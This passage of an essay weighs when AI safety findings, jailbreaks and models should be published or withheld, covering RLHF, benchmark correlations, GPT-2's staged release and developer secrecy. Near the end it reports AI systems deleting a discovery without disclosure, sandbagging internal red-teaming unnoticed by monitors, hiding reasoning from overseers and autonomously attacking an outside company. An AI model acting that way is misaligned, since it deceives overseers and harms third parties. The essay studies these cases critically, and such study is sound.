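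There is also evidence that people misuse jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use them for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. They do not say where either group learned its techniques. Some techniques may have come from research papers, but many jailbreakers post their findings on social media. These cases show that a working jailbreak is valuable to violent people, which is a reason to delay publishing one, but they do not show how much harm a delay would prevent.

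Researchers may be able to put much of the same pressure on developers without publishing the technique. Barton-Cooper made public that SpaceXAI had left a serious report unanswered, without explaining how the jailbreak worked. Attackers already know that every major model has jailbreaks, so news of another helps them much less than the rumour about PHP did. But customers and regulators can learn from it which developers are slow to respond.

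## Does publishing safety research make AI more capable?

Some safety findings, unlike jailbreaks, mainly help engineers build more capable models. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly to make AI safer and companies then used to turn language models into products.

### How human feedback became a product

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This doesn't make it helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. RLHF usually corrects this in three steps. People first write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the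 usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, and the developer adjusts it to earn higher scores. People have to judge only a small share of these answers, because the reward model scores the rest.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023), one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers have to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails. Proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF. Christiano accepted that work on RLHF had sped up AI.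 He guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also doubted that a delay would have been worth much. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and investment would have come later but more abruptly. He thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study models that are close to being dangerous. A commenter objected that people who discovered they had underestimated AI could also decide not to rush ahead.

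In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, argued that the harm was much greater. The figures he and Christiano exchanged were all guesses. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano found this implausible until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment for the year at $200–500 billion, which made the extra 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka thought the extra money sped up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

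They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and to the fact that the public had not noticed how good the models already were. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on written examples and highly rated answers, then added reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. Christiano saw only a modest improvement between the two, though their training data may also have differed. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for threatening users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess is right, RLHF may make the difference between a chatbot that a company can sell and one it can't.

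Somebody else might have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have come up with it or something as good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case against it. Another commenter argued that safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF first, because others would have done it anyway, or caused the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. Developing a method two years earlier brings forward both its benefits and its harms. If others would soon have developed it, both effects are smaller, but this doesn't show which is larger.

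This dispute is mostly about developing RLHF and selling a product that uses it, and less about publishing it. If OpenAI had kept the method secret but still released ChatGPT, investors would have seen the same product. Rivals would have taken longer to copy the method, and outside researchers would have taken longer to study its flaws, such as its tendency to reward answers that merely look right.

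### From induction heads to new designs

One published finding in interpretability informed another group's design. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, circuits in these layers that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and predicts "Lovelace". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

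Attention is expensive, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models are cheaper. They keep a running summary x of the text and update it with each new token u:

x(i) = A·x(i − 1) + B·u(i).

The matrices A and B are learned in training. In 2022, state space models still predicted text less well than Transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In one, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, it reads pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3, then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". They also trained larger models on web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

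| Design | Token after the marker | Matching value | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |

The earlier models could not reliably retrieve what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text. H3 adds both abilities with one part that stores the previous token and another that can store information for the rest of the sequence. If "2" follows "a", one gate lets "2" into storage, and when "a" appears again, a second gate outputs the stored "2".

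A version of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6 and beat the Transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of that improvement came from combining attention with state space layers rather than from the new H3 layer. Fu and colleagues got a diagnosis and a good test from interpretability, but they also drew on older work on state space models and on a form of attention that needs less compute.

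The induction-heads test stayed in use, and *Mamba* (2023) introduced a later state space model that solved it perfectly. According to *CLASP* (2026), large models such as Jamba and Nemotron now mix state space layers with attention. They match or beat pure Transformers on standard benchmarks and cost considerably less to train and run. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, described this type of design as unlikely to become the state of the art, a prediction that now looks too confident. Still, we can't tell from the success of these hybrids how much induction heads contributed. Without Anthropic's paper, the designers would have lacked one useful test, though somebody might have devised a similar one.

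A commenter on the post said that researchers had credited interpretability with other improvements, but none had lasted in the leading models. Hand-designed structure rarely survives as models grow, although attention is an exception. Another exception could matter more than all the failures, so a short record of small effects is only mildly reassuring.

### Safety tests that measure capability

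In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at the overlap between safety and capability across many models. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

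| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
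| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they studied closely tracked models' capability. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

These correlations do not measure the effect of publishing safety research. More capable models may know more about ethics, but it doesn't follow that teaching a model ethics makes it more capable. Still, when a new method raises a score that usually rises with capability, the correlations give some reason to suspect that the method works by making the model better at everything.

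Later studies support the warning but also show that "safety" isn't a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analyses results for 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. In one bias test, for example, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that developers report.

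Even tests that supposedly measure the same safety property often gave conflicting results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused tests that Ren and colleagues had found to be largely separate from capability. Many barely correlated with one another, though the three jailbreak tests did correlate.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found that more capable models were better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the sample grew from 21 models to 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though this change could be due to chance. Two other safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it disappeared across 18. Correlations across a few dozen models are therefore rough. A researcher deciding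 whether to publish a method would learn more by applying it to one model and measuring how much the model's safety and capability each change.

### Does secrecy favour safety?

Leake, who works on AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), took the most restrictive position in 2024 and asked people to stop publishing almost all ideas about AI. Leake argued that nearly every insight helps those racing to build powerful AI more than those trying to make it safe, because the builders have more people and money. Secrecy would slow safety research, but Leake thought publishing would be worse. Leake mostly exempted questions such as which goals an AI should have, since the answers hardly help anyone build one.

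One critic argued that secrecy would slow safety research more than it would slow capability research. If ten times as many people work on capability as on safety, and both groups are equally good at capability work, then moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed up capability progress by only 10%. The side effects of safety research on capability should be smaller than that, while ending publication might slow safety research by half.

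We can turn this into a break-even point. What matters is how much safety work researchers finish before AI reaches a given level of capability, which depends on the speed of safety work divided by the speed of capability work. If publication speeds up capability by a fraction x, and secrecy slows safety work by a fraction L, secrecy helps only if

L < x/(1 + x).

If x is 10%, secrecy must slow safety research by less than about 9%. If x is 1%, the limit is about 1%.

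Leake's conclusion therefore requires safety findings to be unusually useful for capability, or secrecy to slow safety research very little. RLHF is the usual example of such a finding. But if Christiano's estimate of a few tenths of a percent is right, keeping even RLHF secret would be worth only a tiny slowdown in safety research. If Habryka's view of ChatGPT is right, it would be worth a larger one. The formula also uses averages, so it can't rule out secrecy for a single exceptional finding.

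In 2023, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, supported interpretability research and didn't think it was close to advancing capability significantly. But he expected it to reach that point before it made powerful AI safe. He wanted researchers to share findings that could significantly advance capability only within a network of people committed to not using them that way. He thought it much more important to stop publishing research that aims directly at capability.

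This plan requires researchers to notice when their work has become dangerous, which the example of H3 suggests is difficult. The paper on induction heads explained existing models, and another group turned that explanation into a test for new ones. The network would also have to exist before anyone needed it. Nobody could set one up in time for the two bird-flu papers.

People who favour openness argue that it helps small fields most, because publication attracts new researchers and universities and exposes mistakes. Outside criticism may matter more for safety than for capability, because an engineer can test a training trick on a standard benchmark, while many safety ideas have no such test. Advocates of openness also argue that developers ignore most published ideas because few come with evidence that they work. That argument is weaker for good research, since a carefully tested finding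 from a respected laboratory gives rival engineers the evidence they lack.

The small size of the safety field can also be an argument for caution, because most of the people able to use a general insight into neural networks work on making AI more capable. Publishing a finding is easier to defend when only safety researchers have much use for it.

### Separating the safety result

A practical test for a finding is whether researchers can state the safety result without the part that speeds up training.

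Safety is easy to measure separately from capability in the case of calibration, which means that a model knows how likely it is to be right. The Brier score, a common measure of a model's stated probabilities, adds the calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy. If a model is right with probability p and states that probability, the calibration error is zero and the other term is p(1 − p). A model that is right 70% of the time then scores 0.21, while one that is right 90% of the time gets a better score of 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, against 20.1% for calibration error alone. Researchers can report the calibration error separately without losing any of the safety result.

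Interpretability research can pass the test if its aim is narrow. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recommended studying what models value and reporting only the results that bear on a specific safety problem. A developer could report that it can detect deception in one of its models, and how often the detector fails, without publishing a general theory of how the model stores information. Such a report would be harder for outsiders to check. Another commenter pointed out that narrow research can miss problems nobody has thought of yet.

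Redaction could not have separated the safety content of the finding about induction heads from the content that helps capabilities, because any explanation of what these circuits do also describes the task that H3's designers used. RLHF has the same problem, because the procedure that makes a model follow people's wishes also makes it a better product.

Research on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, is only partly separate from research that makes AI more capable. For example, when a model writes a program too complicated for a person to check, a second model could point out the errors. Researchers often test such methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these tests correlated with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, and concluded that many oversight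 methods were repackaged ways of making models more capable. Christiano, who supports such research, also expects it to make AI more useful.

A model's score on GPQA does not measure how well people can oversee it. An oversight experiment can keep the model fixed and measure how often a person who doesn't know the answer reaches it with the model's help, without it, and when the model is trying to mislead them. Researchers can warn other developers against relying on a method that fails by publishing those success rates and the kinds of error that people missed.

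The better a method for supervising AI works, the harder it is to publish safely. Any reliable way of telling good answers from bad ones can also serve as a reward in training, as human judgments do in RLHF. Instructions for building a good AI supervisor can therefore also be used to train a more capable model. Careful wording can't prevent the second use without also preventing the first, so the developer has to decide who should get the instructions.

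## What do AI developers withhold, and why?

AI developers face the same decision about whole models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months and reported what it learned. This staged release was the first large trial of withholding in AI, and OpenAI intended it as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

### Nine months of GPT-2

The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions:

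| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest version of GPT-2 scored only slightly higher than the one before it, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives this as a reason for releasing it. The last three months of delay therefore probably did little to protect readers, since anyone could already download a model that wrote almost as convincingly.

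OpenAI and its partners used the delay to look for dangers and defences, and came to understand the problem better but did not solve it. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to use alone. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones.

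In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no one doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and that determined people could build such a model themselves.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he would release one in defiance of OpenAI, then dropped the plan after talking with the company and other researchers.

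One dissenting group was enough to end the secrecy, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The two Brown University students released their full-size copy before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and noted that the students had never worked on language models before. The students reused much of the code for Grover, the fake-news model. They also tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's designers about technical details, so OpenAI may have missed a chance to persuade them to wait.

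The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a developer could persuade several competitors to hold back for about half a year, but not whether this prevented any harm. OpenAI would have found no misuse if the delay had worked, if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, or if the people misusing it had kept quiet. There was also no similar model released all at once to compare it with.

People disagreed about OpenAI's motives from the start. Many AI researchers accused it of creating hype and complained that they could not check its work, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had helped build Grover and released it in stages too. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted all the fanfare was warranted.

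Later developers could not count on having nine months. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

### From papers to whole models

Researchers normally publish unless they have a reason not to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reversed this rule with a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default research" in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). MIRI would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the policy partly because other researchers could learn from its consequences.

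Outsiders could not learn much about whether MIRI's caution was necessary, because its secrecy policy hid the results that would have shown this. By 2024 MIRI had turned from technical research toward policy and public outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* approved of the change, arguing that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. This argument is a reason to doubt that MIRI's secrecy set the field back much, though outsiders cannot check.

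Leahy, who had decided against releasing a copy of GPT-2, later helped found the safety company Conjecture. In 2022 the company introduced three tiers of secrecy: secret projects, which only named individuals could know about; private ones, which chosen groups could discuss; and public ones. Unlike MIRI's rule, the tiers guard against leaks by colleagues.

The large developers also became more secretive, for reasons that are harder to separate from business interests. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on capability, because it did not want to speed up progress, but it was more open about safety. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that gathered testimony from current and former staff at several developers, quotes a prominent Anthropic researcher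 who described the policy in late 2023 as publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, though not all of it was published.

The same post summarises a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 on Google DeepMind. The company had reportedly begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. Even when nobody has a commercial motive, if each colleague can veto a paper, the most cautious one decides whether it is published. It is unclear whether the embargo still applied in late 2026.

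By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also deciding whether to withhold whole models again, this time because the models could attack computer networks. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was only slightly worse at cyberattacks than Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop customers from using that ability. Anthropic therefore could not control how widely such models spread by withholding its own.

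In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are each open in some ways and closed in others. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses some unreleased models and has a section on what the company redacts. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Yet both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

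### Why a finding stays unpublished

A developer may withhold a safety finding because it is dangerous, because it is commercially valuable, or because it would make the company look bad. Often, though, nobody has had time to write it up, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that this accounts for most unpublished safety work. A good paper takes a lot of effort, and safety teams are busy with the next release. Many useful improvements are also small pieces of engineering that no one thinks worth a paper, even if together they would benefit a rival.

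Developers have the strongest commercial motive to withhold safety research when it also improves their products. For example, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and models sometimes learn to cheat on the tests. A reliable way to prevent cheating would make a model more useful as well as safer, so a developer that found one would have a reason to keep it from competitors. Safety research could also become more valuable if governments tighten the law, because a company that already complies can keep selling while its rivals catch up.

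Concern for reputation can keep developers from publishing good findings as well as bad ones. For example, if a developer publishes a method that makes models much safer but costs too much to use, people will ask why its own products don't use it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI recalled that publishing findings about a problem was much harder without a solution, and that approval came to require more steps over the years.

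A developer might withhold research on deceptive AI to keep it out of future training data. A model trained on such papers might learn to predict that it will be deceptive itself, a possibility that the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". The developer could instead publish the research and filter it out of its own training data, but it could not make other developers do the same.

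Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research on catastrophic risks does get published. Both can be right, because French-Owen was describing a large group that worked mainly on everyday problems such as hate speech, abuse and self-harm, while Gao was describing the much smaller field of catastrophic risks.

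Their accounts differed on whether employees faced pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported meeting resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to catastrophic risks. Gao had not felt such pressure but warned that colleagues might have, since Gao was unusually willing to ignore it. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. One writer happened to reach these few people, so their accounts show that resistance occurred but not how common it was.

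The commercial motive is easier to see in the self-driving car industry, because crash records are of little use to criminals. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their company an edge, rather than as something the public should have. One called data "the new gold", since the first company to develop a solution would reach the market first.

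Interviewees also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its software works. The records are expensive to prepare, and Sandhaus and colleagues found that sharing them was politically difficult even between teams at the same company. The study does not estimate how many crashes this secrecy caused. But it shows that companies will withhold safety information even when there is no serious danger of misuse, so an AI developer's silence is weak evidence that a finding is hazardous.

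The comparison is imperfect because AI developers have been able to sell their models without first having to show that they are safe. A self-driving car company has to pass that test before it can put its cars on the road, which makes knowledge about safety unusually valuable. If governments introduced a similar test for AI, models might become safer, but developers might also keep more of their safety research secret.

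### Telling a hazard from a trade secret

An outsider sees only that a developer has not published something. If the developer would withhold nine out of ten dangerous findings and nine out of ten commercially valuable ones, the withholding alone gives no evidence of which kind a particular finding was. The developer could explain its decision, but a detailed explanation might reveal the finding, and any company protecting its profits could give a vague one.

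How long the silence lasts should in principle be a clue, because each reason ends at a different time:

| Reason for withholding | Typical finding | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A way past a released model's safeguards | When the developer repairs the flaw, or attackers learn of it anyway |
| Commercial advantage | A training method that makes a model safer and more useful | When rivals have an equivalent |
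| Reputation | A problem that nobody can yet solve | When the company has a solution to announce |
| Cost of writing up | A series of small improvements | When somebody has the time |

A delay often fits more than one row. A six-month embargo could protect a product launch or give engineers time to repair a flaw. The reports about Google DeepMind point toward the first explanation only because former staff described the company's concerns.

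Whom a developer tells reveals more about its motives. A company that fears only criminals could share the finding privately with its competitors, which would make their models safer too. If it refuses, fear of criminals cannot be the whole explanation. But a company that sincerely fears faster progress toward dangerous AI has reason to keep a training method from competitors, and a company protecting its profits would do the same. The people who made the decision may not know which motive mattered more.

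The suspicion that a developer is withholding work for publicity can persist even after it has published everything. OpenAI explained why it was holding back the largest GPT-2 model, shared it with four research organisations and released it within the year. Critics could still say that the warnings were good advertising, and the results could not prove them wrong.

### Dangerous models inside the company

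When a company decides a model is too dangerous to release, its own staff and software may still use it. Withholding the model keeps criminals from getting it through a public release, but doesn't protect the public from accidents, theft or whatever the model does inside the company.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised developers in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for concentrating their tests just before public release. A capable AI model can do harm while the developer is still testing it, because it runs on computers with internet connections and valuable files. Toys and cars, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing just before release suits them.

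In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this and other attacks on outside companies by models in internal testing. Hugging Face was not a customer for the models that attacked it and had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

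Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Those with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how many employees agree.

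Anthropic accepted the central point in its reply. A spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address the concern that OpenAI will release a dangerous model, but not the concern about how it uses one before release.

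Anthropic argues in its August report that, at least for some kinds of misbehaviour, its own use of its models is more likely to lead to catastrophe than its customers' use. It also describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that developers have often not deployed safeguards inside their own companies.

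In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes forbidding AI developers from using unreleased models for their own research, so that outsiders can see what is driving progress. From a chart in a partly redacted METR study of Anthropic, Brinton estimates that the company's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between February and September 2026.

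A rule that companies must release a new model before using it in their own research would remove the advantage a company gains by keeping its best model to itself. It would also put pressure on safety decisions, because a company that wanted to use the model would have an incentive to release it to everyone, including attackers. Requiring the company to disclose how it uses the model would give outsiders some of the same information without creating that incentive.

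### When an AI agent makes the decision

Companies increasingly assign research to AI agents, and an agent that finds something dangerous may decide for itself whom to tell. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what four models would do.

Kezin and colleagues asked each model to imagine that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organisation in the only message it could send, and they told it that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt also included two or three other discoveries from the same field, which was mathematics, biology or physics. There were eight main discoveries in each field, five of them dual-use. The researchers never told the model that anything was dangerous, so it had to work that out from the discovery.

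One discovery was a fast way to split large numbers into their prime factors, which would break RSA encryption. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of the proof, read through its routine files and reported only the ordinary findings.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when told about the leaks. In 57% of runs, it deleted the result and did not report the finding. If the two figures cover the same runs, in about a third of them it omitted the finding from its report but left the result where somebody could find it. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always disclosed the deletion in the report when they did.

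Deleting a finding is more drastic than withholding it. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than 20 years, but it still had the papers and could publish them in 1997. An organisation that never learns of a discovery cannot release it once the danger has passed, or prepare for someone else to make it. The other three models' behaviour is easier to defend, because a person who knows that an agent has destroyed something can ask why and correct the agent if it was wrong.

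GPT-5.6's secrecy would also be unreliable. If ten copies made the same discovery and each independently had a 93% chance of leaving it out, the probability that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Copies of one model may well reason alike, in which case a leak would be less likely, but all ten would make the same mistakes.

The experiment used an invented situation, and mentioning the military gave the models an unusually strong reason to stay silent. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. But Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra also quietly underperformed on real safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

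A developer reading an agent's report, like an outsider reading a developer's publications, cannot tell from the text alone whether a result was left out or never found. Unlike the outsider, the developer can record every file the agent opens or deletes. Anyone who checked those records would find that a proof had been deleted, provided the agent could not alter them.

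## Does sharing only with trusted parties work?

In the hypothetical example of a software flaw, telling only the people who could fix it did far less harm than publishing it or keeping it secret. But the researcher knew who those people were, few of them leaked the information, and the fix reached everyone. Real cases seldom meet these conditions. In 2012, nobody could set up a trusted group in time to receive the details of the bird-flu experiments. The leading AI developers have since set up a group for sharing some of their own findings.

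### An agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that drew up the reporting tiers for biology tests, announced the agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed, after a year in which the companies' experts and lawyers worked out what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and at first they shared only with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information:

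| Kind of information | Examples | How another developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Check its own models for the same flaw |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how | Watch for the same attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control | Test its own models for the same ability |

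The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) does not list methods for making models safer among the information members agree to share. It mentions safety research only as one use members may make of what they receive, along with improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. In practice members share somewhat more than the list covers, because they say they have also exchanged "enhanced safety protocols". But a company that found a way to train models not to deceive people would have no obvious way to share it under the agreement. The agreement therefore does more to address misuse than to keep safety researchers from repeating one another's work.

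Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. This rule is easy to follow with a collection of jailbreaks, which is useful mainly for building filters and tests, but harder to follow with news that a competitor's unreleased model can do something new. Engineers who learn that an ability is achievable cannot forget it when they return to their ordinary work, which is the idea hazard Bostrom described.

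In the Forum's early trials, it helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The Forum has since built a confidential system meant to get findings to the teams that can act on them, while protecting trade secrets and complying with competition law. Public descriptions of the system include no deadline for fixing a flaw or disclosing it to the public. Forum members therefore don't face the pressure that Project Zero puts on vendors, who know that the details of a flaw will be published after 90 days.

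In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. Members had used some of it to write guidance on how models should answer questions that could help either a researcher or an attacker, and to build test questions for biology and cybersecurity. The update says that sharing helped members make their models safer, but it doesn't give the number of reports, describe any repairs or say how long they took. The Forum depends on its members for support, so this is weak evidence that the channel works well. It does suggest that direct competitors will share some unwelcome information with one another. Longpre and colleagues found little sign of developers passing on reports of flaws, but they may have missed some of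 this sharing because the channel is confidential.

The Forum's brief of May 2026 is mostly about keeping this kind of sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally tells a government that something has gone wrong. It recommends precise definitions of a reportable incident, enough time to investigate before a full report is due, and staff who can act on reports. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding triggers a legal duty to report it.

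That warning is plausible, since companies already have legal reasons to avoid written records of their models' dangers. But if governments follow the advice, a developer could warn five competitors about a serious weakness without telling any public body. Governments could preserve this sharing and still learn of serious events by basing the duty to report on how serious an event is, whether or not the company has also shared it. A company would then gain nothing by telling only its competitors.

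### Repairing the checks on DNA orders

A case from biology shows trusted sharing from start to finish. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check requests for parts of dangerous organisms or toxins. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and co-authors reported in *Science* that this software could miss versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked only on computers, without making the proteins.

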